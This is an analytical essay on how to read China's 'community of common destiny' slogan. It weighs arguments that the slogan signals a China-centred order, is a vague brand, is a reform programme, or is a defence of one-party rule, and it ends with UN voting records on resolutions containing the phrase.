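Several writers who make this argument draw on history. In the traditional account of what historians call the tribute system, rulers around China sent envoys to the emperor with gifts and acknowledged his superiority. In return, they got trade and were left to govern at home. Rolland describes the system as three rings: a core governed by the emperor's officials, surrounding kingdoms that offered ritual deference in exchange for autonomy, and, beyond them, nomads whom the court regarded mainly as a military threat. She suggests a loose modern equivalent, with Party-ruled China at the core, the countries along the Belt and Road around it, and the United States and other advanced democracies as the dangerous outer ring. James Mattis, then the US defence secretary, was less cautious in 2018, saying that the Ming dynasty appeared to be Beijing's model, "albeit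 in a more muscular manner".

The comparison with imperial China is attractive because it would explain how a government could sincerely promise not to dominate anyone and still expect obedience. In the idealized version of the imperial order, the emperor did not need to conquer his neighbours because they deferred to him, both because it was proper and because they benefited from it.

Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, gave the idea its modern form in *The Tianxia System* (2005). According to openDemocracy's *China's grand strategy in a post-western world*, he started from the view that if China hoped to be a world power, it had to create new concepts of the world from its own traditions. He thinks an international system of self-interested states will always be anarchic and violent, and he would instead make the whole world the basic unit of politics.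 His example is the Zhou dynasty, which began about 3,000 years ago. *All under Heaven*, a review of his later book of that name, reports that Zhao would deny seeking any kind of Chinese dominance and that he treats *tianxia* as a "method" for improving the world.

Callahan (2008) disagreed in *Chinese visions of world order*, arguing that *tianxia* "presents a new hegemony" that updates imperial China's hierarchy for the present century. If politics is to serve the world as a whole, somebody has to say what the world needs, and a theory built from Chinese tradition suggests that China will. *Hegemony in Chinese* makes a similar criticism of Yan Xuetong, another prominent Chinese scholar, who argues that China will be a "humane authority" and not a hegemon. The Chinese word for hegemony implies immorality as well as leadership, so a state that considers itself moral can renounce hegemony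 while keeping the hierarchy.

But Callahan also concluded that *tianxia* would matter most in China's domestic politics, where it blurs the line between nationalism and cosmopolitanism. Anyone who cites him as evidence about Beijing's foreign policy needs to account for that conclusion too.

The old system may also not have worked as its admirers believe. *Whither Chinese IR?* quotes the scholar Hun Joon Kim, who writes that from the periphery the voluntary submission and moral leadership look like "myths" and were really "the results of structural power". This weakens Zhao's argument, which depends on the system having been benign, but it does little harm to Ford's, because Ford could reply that structural power is what Beijing wants back. According to The China Story's *Tianxia 天下*, some of Zhao's critics in China think that he misunderstands the Zhou dynasty, and others warn that he is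 reviving a China-centred hierarchy.

There is less support for the claim that any of this guides policy today. Rolland herself says a full return of *tianxia* is as far-fetched as feudalism would be as a model for European integration. According to China Books Review's *All Under Heaven* (2025), the Chinese state cares less about the substance of the idea than about its usefulness in discrediting the American-led order. The historian Craig Smith, in *The Ghost of Asianism in China's Diplomatic Slogans* (2022), warns against overstating the links between current slogans and Confucian thought, and finds only a superficial resemblance to Japan's wartime propaganda. Yet he also writes of Beijing's focus on development "in a future Sinocentric order", so one can doubt the historical analogy and still accept something like the order reading.

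Tsang and Cheung's argument depends most on the analogy. Their date of 2049–50 is the Party's own deadline for national rejuvenation, but that rejuvenation means *tianxia* ("all under heaven") is their interpretation. E-International Relations' *Deciphering Xi Jinping's Community of Shared Future for Mankind* explains that the 2023 white paper invokes *datong*, or "great harmony", a Confucian vision of a society without selfish accumulation. The full phrase contains the words "all under heaven", but it has nothing to do with envoys bearing tribute. The argument for a China-centred order would be stronger without *tianxia*, which adds very little evidence.

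### Does *mingyun* imply a decree?

Another argument starts from *mingyun*, the Chinese word for destiny, which E-International Relations splits into its two characters. *Ming* can mean a decree or reward that leaders hand down to subordinates, and also a path of life beyond human control. *Yun* means to revolve, as seasons and dynasties do. Together, on this account, they convey mandate, fate and destiny. The argument continues that because Beijing changed only the English translation, the Chinese wording must express Beijing's real intention, and that this wording implies a superior who issues decrees.

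The dictionary senses are correct, but a compound word does not keep every sense of its parts. *Ming* also appears in *shengming*, the ordinary Chinese word for life, where it does not suggest a decree. How people have used the phrase is a better guide to its meaning. People's Daily called the Japanese companies and farmers a community of destiny, though neither group was giving the other orders. The Party's newspaper would also hardly have welcomed the phrase from a Japanese prime minister if it implied a superior and a subordinate.

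The case that *mingyun* suggests inevitability is stronger. The same article argues that the slogan inherits Marx's belief that history is heading towards a particular destination, which fits the white papers' warnings about countries that history will abandon. Xu and Guo give the word a graver meaning. In Rolland's translation, they write that one cannot talk about destiny "without touching upon life and death", or about destiny among nations without touching upon the rise and fall of powers.

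Even so, specialists disagree about what the word implied when Hu Jintao used it of Taiwan in 2007. Rolland took him to imply that two politically different entities could have reasonably good relations, while Smith took him to mean that Taiwan's future as part of China was inevitable. Since the word can support both readings, its use does not establish who is supposed to be in charge of the world.

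### Objections and replies

The five-step argument now has to stand on its own. Its first step is that formulations bind officials. They do, but only to repeat the wording, and an official can repeat a phrase for years without knowing what it requires. Brown, in the roundtable by Lampton and colleagues, finds Xi's ideology neither accessible nor immediately attractive even to Chinese people outside the Party, and wonders why so many foreigners credit it with such power. Tsang and Cheung reply that people need not understand an ideology to absorb it, because the Party can reduce it to catchphrases. This is a good answer if the aim is loyalty at home, but a catchphrase is poorly suited to steering thousands of diplomats, bankers and police trainers towards the same world order, because it does not specify what they should build.

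There is little disagreement about the slogan's high rank, but much of its content predates that rank. Tobin traces the central ideas to 1954, when Premier Zhou Enlai proposed to India what became the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence, which include respect for sovereignty and non-interference in internal affairs. Jiang Zemin repeated them in the 1990s as a "new security concept", and Hu Jintao did so in 2005 as a "harmonious world". China in 1954 was poor and had just fought a costly war in Korea. A government in that position asks for non-interference because it fears interference, so the same request today does not by itself show that China plans to lead.

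Tobin replies that China's power has changed what the request means, and that the wording has changed too. Chinese leaders used to say that China should "actively participate" in reforming global governance. In June 2018 Xi told the country's diplomats to "take an active part in leading" the reform. Rolland adds that at the 2017 Party congress Xi had spoken of making China a "global leader" in national strength and international influence. This evidence shows that Xi wants China to lead, which the white papers also say, but a country can lead a reform without becoming the centre of the order that results.

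The third step, about alliances and liberal norms, has the best support. Xi explicitly objects to alliances. His calls to respect every civilization are also political because, as Rolland explains, the Party often uses "civilization" to mean a social and political model. On that reading, asking countries not to replace other civilizations means asking them to leave undemocratic governments alone.

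But a government can oppose American dominance without seeking its own. Rolland quotes Peng Guangqian, a retired general and government adviser, who describes the order that the Belt and Road will bring mostly by what it will lack, such as ideological tests, economic blockades and attempts to change other countries' political systems. Rolland finds no explicit account of how the new order would work, but writes that the "only certainty" is that China would be "the regnant power". Peng's description does not establish that China would dominate, which is the point in dispute.

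In *China*, the Chatham House study that called Beijing's vision "Westphalian", Fravel (2025) writes that China's leaders want American power and liberal ideas to have less influence. In his account, they also think that a state's influence should match its capabilities, which would give the most powerful states special prerogatives. This conflicts with the white papers' promise of equality between large and small countries. But if the United States and perhaps Russia and India had these prerogatives too, the resulting hierarchy would not be centred on China.

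The best reply is that sovereign equality plus bilateral "consultation" can produce deference even if no doctrine calls for it, regardless of anyone's intentions. When no third party enforces the rules, the stronger side gains, whatever the two sides have said about fairness. E-International Relations gives the South China Sea as an example. Beijing prefers to settle its disputes there through bilateral talks, and each of the other claimants is far weaker than China. The Philippines has an American treaty and a favourable legal ruling behind it. If both lost their force, Manila would start to give way in advance, without Beijing having to demand it.

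This seems right for Southeast Asia but much less convincing for the whole world. The mechanism that would give China primacy in its own region would create other centres elsewhere. Without NATO, the strong neighbour Poland would have to worry about is Russia, and without American influence in South Asia, Nepal and Sri Lanka would still have India next door.

It also weakens the fourth step, the claim that China would gain most. China would gain a great deal, but Russia might gain more for its size, and every government that Washington has sanctioned would gain something. Even if China did gain most, that would not show that it had planned the outcome.

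Defenders of the order reading answer that Chinese writers openly discuss the benefits and suggest how to obtain them. Rolland cites the scholar Sun Jisheng, who recommends that China gain more influence in existing institutions and also found new ones that it can "influence from the beginning". Sun also favours holding international meetings in China, where foreign guests are more likely to endorse Chinese ideas. She points to a 2017 human rights forum in Beijing, attended by more than 300 representatives of 70 countries and international organizations. It ended with a declaration that each country could foster human rights according to its own conditions.

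The hardest question in the argument is how far scholars like Sun, or Xu and Guo, speak for the leadership. Rolland makes a reasonable case for listening to them. The Party has told academics to supply the theory for a new order. Two academics have lectured the Politburo on global governance, and about a dozen made presentations at a symposium Xi held in 2016. The Party also controls research funding and punishes dissent. In 2019 Tsinghua University suspended Xu Zhangrun, a law professor who had publicly criticized the Party's policies. Rolland therefore treats a state research grant as a sign that the system takes a scholar's ideas seriously.

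Her own sources suggest some caution about that. She quotes the sinologist Chloé Froissart, who says that Chinese social scientists have learned to package their projects in Party language to get funding. The state fund supported more than 3,100 projects in 2019 alone, so a patient reader could find a frank statement of almost any ambition. Because the Party censors ideas it won't tolerate, Xu and Guo's description of a bloc of countries on China's side, united by an enemy, shows that the idea is acceptable in Beijing, but not that it is policy. Rolland concedes that it is "impossible to assess the full impact" of such work on the leadership.

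More recent Chinese writing has a similar limit. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs' *China rises in an unstable world* (2026) surveys forecasts by Chinese analysts and finds that they expect China to gain influence and increasingly take centre stage. These are predictions, and most give no timeframe.

Conduct is better evidence than scholarship, and Tobin offers an example. In January 2018 China's ambassador in London celebrated a "Golden Era" in relations with Britain. That September a British warship, HMS *Albion*, sailed near the Paracel Islands, which China occupies and other states claim. China's foreign ministry warned that this would harm relations, and the state-run China Daily suggested that Britain's hopes of a trade deal after Brexit were at risk. The dispute was about territory rather than Party rule, so it fits the order reading somewhat better than the regime-protection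 reading. But great powers ordinarily threaten countries after they have acted, and the case would show deference only if London had decided not to send the ship.

### The version that survives best

In the version of this argument that best withstands these objections, Beijing wants American alliances and liberal political standards to lose their hold on China. It expects that many governments, mostly in Asia and the developing world, will then defer to it on matters it cares about, but it does not want to govern those countries or pay for their defence. This version does not depend on *tianxia*, the etymology of *mingyun* or the existence of a blueprint. The slogan conveys the general aim but leaves the resulting order vague, perhaps because nobody in Beijing has worked it out.

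This is close to Rolland's partial hegemony, and more recent assessments are similar. According to UC San Diego's *China Forum Jan 2026 Takeaways* (2026), experts at the forum judged that Beijing wants to displace "select features" of the American-led order and to lead selectively, above all in economics and technology. They did not think it wanted the burdens of leadership as Washington has carried them. The Finnish Institute of International Affairs' *Xi Jinping thought and China's future foreign policy*, written after the 2017 Party congress, supports the regional part of this reading. It found no concrete sign of the community globally, but saw China building a regional one in Central and Southeast Asia through the Belt and Road.

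By the definition used here, this would be a China-centred order in parts of Asia and something less elsewhere. It could become fully China-centred if China also came to set the main rules for trade, finance and technology. According to the RAND report, Party strategists want China to set the rules for much of the global economy, but that does not mean it will.

The China-centred reading is also hard to separate from the regime-protection reading. Beneath the rhetoric, Rolland finds a vision that is "strikingly narrow and parochial" and mostly concerned with making the world safe for China's rise under the Party. Tsang and Cheung put Xi's grip on power first. Perhaps the leadership wants deference because it is the surest protection for the regime. Telling the two readings apart requires looking at disputes in which nobody questions the Party's right to rule.

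Several things would count heavily against even this modest version. Beijing could submit a maritime dispute with a weaker neighbour to a tribunal, lose, and comply. There could be a long record of partners turning down Chinese technology or welcoming American warships and going unpunished when China could easily have punished them. China could also back a change that strengthened a rival, such as a permanent Security Council seat for India or Japan, without getting anything in return. The strongest evidence would be an American withdrawal from part of Asia after which Beijing let its neighbours go on defying it over fishing grounds and ports.

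## The arguments that it is a label, a reform programme or a defence of one-party rule

Zeng (2020) argues in *Slogan Politics* that the slogan had no clear definition when Xi took it up, and that the same was true of two of his other phrases, the Belt and Road Initiative and a "new type of great power relations" with the United States. Officials, scholars and foreign governments supplied most of the meaning later, so analysts will not find a blueprint for a China-centred order in the original phrase.

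Zeng's account is the most developed version of the branding reading. Zeng argues that leaders use a slogan to declare an intention, test who supports them, persuade the public and ask scholars for ideas, and that they can do all of this without having a plan.

### How a vague phrase acquires a meaning

The process starts when a leader needs a phrase of his own, partly to distinguish himself from his predecessor. Officials usually repeat it to prove their loyalty, but according to *Slogan Politics*, local officials can ignore a weak leader's slogan.

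Universities and think tanks then work out what the phrase might mean, as the leadership wants them to. Scholars tend to interpret the slogan in terms of their own field. For example, Wang and Jiang (2022) wrote *How can a community with a shared future for mankind connect* for a journal of Latin American studies, as part of a numbered research project on the slogan.

Government departments do the same with more at stake. Beijing introduced the term "core interests" to tell foreigners where it would never compromise. China's forestry sector then promoted its programme for retiring farmland, which was meant to reduce erosion and flooding, as a core interest. *Narrating China's Belt and Road Initiative*, an article that takes the same approach as Zeng's book, recounts this episode and explains that Beijing can't always correct such claims, because saying openly that some disputed waters were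 not a core interest would enrage nationalists at home.

Foreign governments come last. Beijing welcomes any foreign leader who repeats the phrase, and sometimes keeps it vague so that more of them will. Chinese media can then present the repetition as proof that the Party has restored China to its rightful place in the world. When Xi spoke about the slogan at an anniversary event in 2024, Global Times, a state-run newspaper, quoted a Brazilian scholar who felt "immensely honored" to be invited. Zeng thinks the slogans work mainly on the domestic audience. He finds that they have persuaded few people abroad, considering how much China has spent promoting them.

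### One slogan that grew and one that faded

On visits to Kazakhstan and Indonesia in autumn 2013, Xi proposed the Belt and Road as a policy for China's neighbours. Beijing extended it to Africa and Eastern Europe in 2014 and opened it to every country in 2015. *Narrating China's Belt and Road Initiative* quotes an interviewee who attributed this growth to "unexpected enthusiastic" interest from abroad.

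Chinese provinces were just as enthusiastic, because a place in the initiative could bring them tax relief and money from the central government. Xi'an and Luoyang each claimed to be the starting point of the ancient Silk Road. At least four provinces claimed to be the start of the sea route, and others with less history invented a "porcelain origination point" and a "tea origination point". In March 2015, after a year and a half of this lobbying, Beijing published guidelines that named 18 provinces. Inner Mongolia was among them, although it had been absent from a planning meeting of 15 provinces in December 2013.

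Jiangsu, a rich coastal province, had attended that meeting, and Xi had personally called it an "intersection point" of the land and sea routes, but the guidelines left it out. Two hours before they appeared, its governor gave a speech at the Boao Forum on Jiangsu's contribution. A provincial adviser publicly called the omission of one of its ports "mismatched, unwise and unusual". The provincial government quoted Xi's words in its own defence and went ahead with its plans almost unchanged. If Beijing could not make a province follow its guidelines on Xi's best-known foreign policy, even after Xi had centralized power, it is unlikely to have been directing the whole initiative from a master plan.

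*Understanding China's 'Belt and Road Initiative'* (Jones and Zeng, 2019) concludes that the Belt and Road is not a coherent grand strategy. The squabbling does not quite support that conclusion. Members of the US Congress fight over which district gets to build a warship, but this does not mean that the United States has no naval strategy. The Jiangsu affair shows that Beijing did not control the details, but it leaves open whether Beijing had a purpose broad enough to accommodate them.

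The slogan "new type of great power relations" did not last as long. Xi introduced it on a visit to the United States in 2012, as vice president, and pressed it on Barack Obama the following year. It stood for no conflict, no confrontation, mutual respect and "win-win cooperation". American officials agreed to talk about a "new model" of relations but mostly avoided the words "great power", which alarmed Japan. According to The National Interest's *Another Sign that U.S.-China Relations are Souring*, they wanted to please Xi and hoped to give the phrase their own meaning. John Kerry, then secretary of state, insisted that it did not mean dividing the world into spheres of influence.

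Then China built up islands in the South China Sea, the two governments quarrelled over hacking, and Washington lost interest. At their annual talks in 2015, the Chinese side used the phrase more than a dozen times in speeches and newspaper articles, while no American official used it in public. Zeng, who had reviewed 141 Chinese articles on the subject, found no fixed strategic intention behind the phrase and no real substance in it.

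Anyone could gain something by repeating the Belt and Road slogan, such as tax relief for a province or a port for a foreign government, and no single refusal could stop it. But the slogan of a "new type" of relations with Washington offered nothing to a province such as Jiangsu, and it needed the agreement of the US government, which could end it by no longer repeating it.

Like the Belt and Road, the community of common destiny needs no particular party's consent, and institutions can easily attach themselves to it. India's World's *Harmony means hierarchy* (2025) reports that one Beijing university founded an institute for the slogan in 2019 and opened a branch for studying it in Islamabad the next year. The foreign minister opened another research centre, at a second Beijing university, in January 2025. If the branding reading is right, the slogan should keep spreading like this and mean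 less as it does.

But Xi seems to have wanted recognition as an equal for more than a decade, under at least two different phrases. Nye (2026), in *Beijing Redefines Stability as Non-Interference*, writes that Xi was claiming equal standing with the United States in 2013. In May 2026 Trump agreed to some version of a new formula, "constructive strategic stability", which a retired Chinese colonel described as the first American recognition of China as a peer. Semafor noted that the Chinese embassy in Washington promised this formula was "not a slogan". Nye sees it as a downgrade, because it no longer centres on partnership and cooperation. Even Zeng and Breslin, in *China's 'new type of Great Power relations'*, think that Xi promoted the earlier phrase to create strategic space for China. In his book, Zeng also describes China's big slogans as assertions of its regional, "if not global",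 leadership, which concedes a fair amount to the people he argues against.

### Old principles under new names

A simpler argument that the slogan is branding starts from its history, which Tobin traced from the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence through Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao to Xi. The China Media Project, which studies Party language, lists the five principles as sovereignty, non-aggression, non-interference, equality and mutual benefit, and peaceful coexistence. The white papers repeat nearly all of them.

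The overlap is clearest in the Global Security Initiative. *China's Global Security Initiative at Two* (Fravel, 2024) traces most of the initiative's six commitments to the Five Principles or to Jiang. The Jamestown Foundation's *The Global Security Initiative* calls it an umbrella for policies China was already pursuing.

Beijing hardly denies that the slogan builds on older ideas. In June 2024, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Xi called it the most effective way to "sustain, promote and upgrade" the Five Principles. *The Historic Step from Peaceful Coexistence to a Shared Future for Humanity* (Wang Yi, 2024), an article by the foreign minister, makes the same claim of continuity and progress in its title. The claim of progress has some merit, because states can coexist by leaving each other alone, but they have to build a community, and someone has to organize that work.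 Whether this difference matters depends on what Beijing does with it, and the repackaging argument shows only that most of the slogan's contents are familiar.

Nathan and Zhang (2022), in *'A Shared Future for Mankind'*, compare China's rhetoric with its conduct. They describe the slogan as "at once both egalitarian and hierarchical", because it presents China as one developing country among many and as a major leader with influence over the others. They also find that China adjusts its message to the audience. According to *What does China's foreign policy really look like?*, Chuniversiteit's blog summary of their article, Beijing tells ethnic Chinese abroad, an estimated 60 million people, that the Chinese dream depends on them too, and it brings up socialism mainly with Cuba, Vietnam, Laos and North Korea.

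China's conduct matches the egalitarian half of the message poorly. According to Chuniversiteit's summary, China has treated foreign citizens of Chinese descent as its own subjects and has relied on force in territorial disputes where it promises negotiation. Its aid also falls short of the message. The emergency aid for developing countries that Xi announced in September 2022 came to €215 million, according to Institut Montaigne's *China Trends 14*.

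The gap between promising equality and using force counts against reading the slogan literally. It does little to separate the other readings, because a government bent on dominance would show the same gap. The tailoring of the message is better evidence for branding, since a government following one doctrine would have less reason to emphasize different things in Havana and Jakarta. But Nathan and Zhang also report that leading Chinese scholars of international relations tend to place China at the top more openly than officials do, as Rolland also found.

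### What a vague label can do

Henry Tugendhat, an analyst at the Washington Institute, an American think tank, accepts nearly all of the branding reading's points about vagueness but disagrees with its conclusion. In *China's Global Initiatives Are Worth Taking Seriously* (2025), he writes that the Global Governance Initiative offers very little in practice. But a vague initiative is easy to join. Cuba and Nigeria expressed support for it through their own media within weeks. Syria's new government would probably avoid the Global Security Initiative, because its army includes Uyghur fighters whom Beijing regards as terrorists, but it could endorse the governance initiative without embarrassment. Governments can also read their own hopes into the governance initiative, even ones that conflict with China's aims.

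Vagueness also lets Beijing claim successes afterwards. When it brokered the restoration of relations between Saudi Arabia and Iran in 2023, Chinese media credited the Global Security Initiative, which had never mentioned such a goal. An Asian diplomat made a darker version of the argument in The Diplomat's *China's Xi Proposes Global Security Initiative* (2022), saying that China proposes a framework too large for anyone to oppose fully and then uses it "bit by bit" against the United States.

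Taking credit for the Saudi–Iranian deal was still branding, if good branding. A label is more than branding only if accepting it restricts what a government does later. Erickson and Liff warned of this danger in *Not-So-Empty Talk* (2014), when Obama's officials were repeating Xi's phrase about great powers. According to Nye, the 2026 formula could work this way, because Washington has agreed to "stability" and Beijing can now present any new tariff, export control or arms sale to Taiwan as an American breach of it.

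Trump did leave the summit saying that a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan was "in abeyance" and depended on China. But he had also gone to Beijing wanting to sell soybeans and Boeing aircraft, and he badly needed Chinese rare earths, so the phrase probably had very little to do with it. Tugendhat is right that the initiatives deserve attention, but the examples so far suggest that they make China's existing leverage easier to use and would do little without it.

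### The case for reform

Chinese officials would object to this way of reading the slogan. They describe it as a fair proposal to give developing countries, where most of the world's people live, more seats and votes within the United Nations system. In 2025 The Diplomat's *What China Wants With Global Governance* said that China publicly presents itself as guardian of the existing order and advocate of "true multilateralism", though it still relies heavily on dealing with countries one at a time.

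Some Western scholars find this at least partly credible. In *China's Grand Strategy under Xi Jinping* (2020), Goldstein counts reform as one of three elements in Xi's strategy and thinks that Xi has moved from talking about it to acting on it. Nathan sees hierarchy in the slogan, but he writes in *What Exactly Is America's China Policy?* (2022) that China has put forward no rival vision of world order and seeks more influence in the present one. He adds that China is more faithful than the United States to norms such as sovereignty and non-interference, but he also thinks that it wants to weaken American alliances in Asia.

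The complaint about representation does not come only from China, either. Tugendhat points out that Brazil used its 2024 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to call for "profound reform" of the United Nations and the World Trade Organization, and that this may have inspired the Chinese initiative. Brazil's version had clearer aims and a deadline.

Other sympathetic readers want more than new quotas. *On the Threshold of a New International Order*, a 2023 collection by Yang, Yao and colleagues, presents Chinese essays to foreign readers, with an editorial by Vijay Prashad, a left-wing Indian historian. Its contributors write about building "a new international system", and one proposes "new three rings" around China in response to decoupling. Readers who welcome China's proposals for these reasons hope for more than Beijing says it is offering.

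### Reforms that would cost China something

Any government will support reforms that benefit it. Realigning quotas at the International Monetary Fund would give developing countries more votes, but it would also give China more, because quotas are supposed to reflect the size of a country's economy. China's support for realignment therefore doesn't show whether it would support redistribution when it stands to lose, which is the more useful test.

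China's record on Security Council reform is poor. Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia have long wanted to change the Council's permanent membership, and Tugendhat notes that China has blocked their proposals in the past. It's hard to think of a plainer case of underrepresentation than India, which is the world's most populous country and has no permanent seat, but India is also China's rival. Beijing now gives priority to Africa, where a new member would not strengthen an Asian competitor.

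Defenders of the reform reading can answer that none of the five permanent members has given up its veto and that all of them consider their rivals when they discuss new seats, so China may only be behaving as badly as the others. This is a reasonable defence of China, but it abandons much of the reform reading, because the slogan is supposed to offer something better than the habits of the existing great powers.

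Cotton is a less famous but perhaps more telling test, because it involves no strategic rivalry. Benin, Burkina Faso, Chad and Mali, which are among the poorest countries in the Global South, export cotton and cannot match the subsidies of larger producers. By Tugendhat's figures, China spent $41 billion on its cotton farmers between 2010 and 2019, while the United States spent about $7 billion ($700 million a year). At the World Trade Organization, China and India have recently sided with the United States, Japan and Europe in defending farm subsidies. The reform the four African countries need would cost Beijing money but would not threaten its security.

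China has, however, promised to seek no new special treatment in trade talks, though with its export industries it needs such treatment much less than it once did. Tugendhat observes that China's enthusiasm for the trade organization is self-interested because its growth relies on export markets, while poorer countries with weak industries may want more drastic change.

So China wants redistribution, mostly from the United States and Europe, but loses interest when it would come from China. One would expect this from an ordinary great power with a good argument. It makes the official promise of an order with no dominant power harder to believe, though it doesn't establish that Beijing wants to dominate.

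### Making the world safe for the Party

In *A World Safe for Autocracy* (2019), Weiss, a political scientist then at Cornell University, thinks China's leaders mostly fear losing power at home. They have weakened liberal values abroad and made life easier for other authoritarian governments, but in her view they did so to secure the Party's position, not as part of a campaign to defeat democracy.

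Her first piece of evidence is that other countries could copy little of the Chinese system. Few have a domestic market or labour supply as large as China's, or a ruling party that reaches into every part of society. Xi seems to agree, since he told foreign leaders in 2017 that China would not export its model and that "managing our own affairs well" was its biggest contribution to building the community of common destiny.

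China's votes in the Security Council support her more strongly. Beijing has not protected autocrats consistently, as it would have if its aim were to shield them as such. It voted several times for sanctions on Iran and North Korea. In 2011 it voted for sanctions on Libya and for referring Muammar al-Qaddafi, the country's dictator, to the International Criminal Court, and then did not block the resolution that authorized military intervention. During the war in Syria, it vetoed only resolutions that it thought threatened to remove the government by force. After seeing outside intervention help overthrow Qaddafi, Beijing seems to have wanted to keep the practice from spreading.

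In *How China Exports Authoritarianism*, Edel and Shullman (2021) reject the claim that the Party doesn't export its system. They cite a July 2021 speech in which Xi told Party officials to share the story of the Party's success with the rest of the world, and they argue that Chinese money and technology are fuelling repression in many countries.

Weiss had anticipated part of this. She acknowledges that Chinese companies have sold surveillance systems to Ecuador, Iran, Kenya, Venezuela and Zimbabwe, but distinguishes selling a camera from intending to remake the buyer's government. Ecuador began installing its system with Chinese help in 2011, and a new administration that took office in 2017 began investigating how its predecessor had abused it. Her answer addresses China's intentions better than the effects of the sales. A Venezuelan dissident has little reason to care whether the Party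 meant to strengthen the Venezuelan state or only to sell it equipment. But intentions help predict what Beijing would do next, and a speech about telling the Party's story is weak evidence that Beijing intends to remake other governments.

In her later work Weiss tries to explain why China compromises on some issues and not on others. *A World Safe for Autocracy*, an account of a seminar she gave by the Stanford research centre APARC, says the Party's legitimacy rests on sovereignty, security and development. The more an issue touches these, the harder it is for Beijing to compromise and the more likely foreign pressure is to backfire. Taiwan is central, and no important group in China disputes the policy. Climate and trade policy are also central, but local governments and industries fight over them, so outsiders have more chance of influencing the result. UN peacekeeping is peripheral,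 and China has often been flexible on it.

The pillars can conflict. China has given ground in some border disputes to improve security at home. It has also limited its support for Russia's war in Ukraine because, Weiss argues, it fears sanctions on its own economy more than it values solidarity between autocrats. She concludes that democracies and autocracies could coexist if they stopped interfering in each other's societies.

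This framework explains almost too much. Nationalism is part of the sovereignty pillar, so a dispute over a reef can count as a matter of regime survival. When Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, flew to Taiwan in 2022, people on Chinese social media called for the military to shoot down her plane, and one man told Weiss that his 14-year-old son had stayed up past bedtime to watch it land. A leadership facing that public may well feel unsafe if it backs down. But if development is a pillar too, cotton subsidies also protect the regime, and very little that China could do would count against the theory.

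A fearful government can still have ambitious aims. The Miller Center's *The Irony of China* argues that the American-led order presented the Party with a dilemma, because China would either have to become democratic or never rise very far. The Party escaped by growing rich without democratizing, and it is now trying to change the order that had put it under pressure. In 2018 three American airlines removed references to Taiwan from their websites because Beijing insisted. If the Party feels threatened by the wording of a foreign company's website, even its defensive aims reach far beyond China's borders.

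### Why both aims produce the same texts

Foot (2021) describes a debate over whether Beijing wants only to make the world safe for autocracy or wants to shrink the space that liberal democracies need. Official documents can't settle this, because almost every demand in them would serve either aim.

| Demand in the official texts | Use to a Party afraid of losing power | Use to a state seeking dominance |
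|---|---|---|
| Non-interference | Foreigners stop supporting dissidents | Small neighbours lose outside backers |
| No unilateral sanctions | Outsiders can't squeeze the economy until the regime cracks | Washington loses a means of punishing China's partners |
| Partnerships instead of alliances | Fewer hostile forces near China's borders | Each neighbour faces China alone |
| Each country defines democracy for itself | One-party rule becomes as legitimate as any other system | American claims to leadership lose their moral basis |
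| Respect for "core interests" | Taiwan and Xinjiang are closed subjects | Other states learn to give way in advance |

Chinese leaders may not separate the two aims. The Center for Strategic Translation's *Community of Common Destiny for All Mankind* reports that officials and Party intellectuals have long complained that the present order is bad for the Party's continued rule and does not fit China's advance towards the centre of the world stage. They see no need to choose between these complaints while the United States is in the way of both goals.

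If Washington sincerely gave up promoting democracy in China and lifted its sanctions over Xinjiang, a Party that wanted safety could relax and should demand less of other countries, while a Party that wanted deference would keep asking for more. The formula of May 2026 is an early hint that the Party wants deference. Nye argues that Beijing is stretching non-interference, once a principle about sovereignty, to cover strategic competition, so that an American export control counts as a kind of interference. That demand goes beyond being left alone to govern, although Weiss could reply that a slower economy would also endanger the Party.

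A cleaner test would be how Beijing responds to other countries' dealings with each other. The Party's hold on power does not depend on whether Kenya buys its telecoms equipment from Sweden, or whether Chile signs a trade agreement without China. If Beijing punished governments for such decisions, fear for the regime would explain it poorly, and the order reading would explain it much better.

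## How other governments have responded

Most governments that have taken a position on the slogan have done so at the United Nations, where China began putting it into resolutions in 2017. The Commission for Social Development included it in a text on African development that February, and the Security Council included it in a resolution on Afghanistan in March. By late 2017 it was also in resolutions of the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and security. According to The Diplomat's *‘A Community of Shared Future’* (2017), hardly any foreign media noticed.

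Syed Akbaruddin was India's ambassador to the UN as the phrase spread there. His 2020 newspaper column, *Beijing likes to talk about “community of shared future of mankind”*, recounts that a 2018 General Assembly resolution called for a community of shared future "in cyberspace", Secretary-General António Guterres spoke warmly of the idea, and UN agencies began using the wording in their own documents. But the Lowy Institute's *General Assembly resolutions*, a count of phrases that China promotes, shows that up to September 2022 none of them appeared in more than five of the hundreds of resolutions the Assembly adopts each year.

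Drafters usually put the phrase in a resolution's preamble, which explains why states are acting and contains no requests. A government that doesn't object gives up very little at the time. Removing the phrase later is harder because diplomats normally start each year's resolution from the previous year's text.

### The recorded votes

China showcased the slogan in a resolution at the UN Human Rights Council, a body of 47 states in Geneva. The preamble of *Promoting mutually beneficial cooperation in the field of human rights* (2018) refers to building "a community of shared future for human beings". Much of the text is conventional, and it reaffirms that every state must protect human rights whatever its political system. But it also calls for outside help on human rights to come at a state's request and follow that state's priorities. A government that jails its critics could therefore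 decide which problems foreigners help with, as the regime-protection reading would predict.

The UN Human Rights Council adopted the 2018 resolution on mutually beneficial cooperation by 28 votes to 1, with 17 abstentions. Brazil, Mexico, South Africa and the Philippines voted for it, while Britain, Germany, Japan and Australia abstained. Australia said that the drafters had tried to accommodate other views but that the text still lacked balance (Australian Mission to the United Nations, *Resolution on Promoting Mutually Beneficial Cooperation in the Field of Human Rights*, 2018). Only the United States voted against. The American diplomat Jason Mack said that the "feel good" language was meant to benefit autocratic states at the expense of their people (Malaysiakini, *US and China clash at UN rights forum on Beijing text*).

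When China brought a new version in June 2020, the vote was 23 to 16 with 8 abstentions, according to The Wire, an Indian news site. The Council's membership rotates, so the totals are not strictly comparable, but rotation cannot explain all of the change. Ukraine, which had abstained in 2018, voted against, as did the Council's EU members. India abstained, and its diplomat said phrases like "community of shared future" had not found universal acceptance. The Council adopted a further version in 2021.

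The First Committee's votes are a better record of responses over time, because every UN member can take part and the resolutions return each year. The phrase has appeared in two resolutions on weapons in outer space, both sponsored by Russia with China's support. One discourages states from being the first to place weapons there, and the other seeks further measures against an arms race. Xinhua's *UN General Assembly First Committee includes "community of shared future for humankind"* (2022) reports that no state rejected the phrase in its first two years. From 2019, some countries asked for separate votes on the paragraphs containing it. Li Song, China's disarmament ambassador, called this "outright political manipulation" and described the phrase as a neutral term without ideological undertones.

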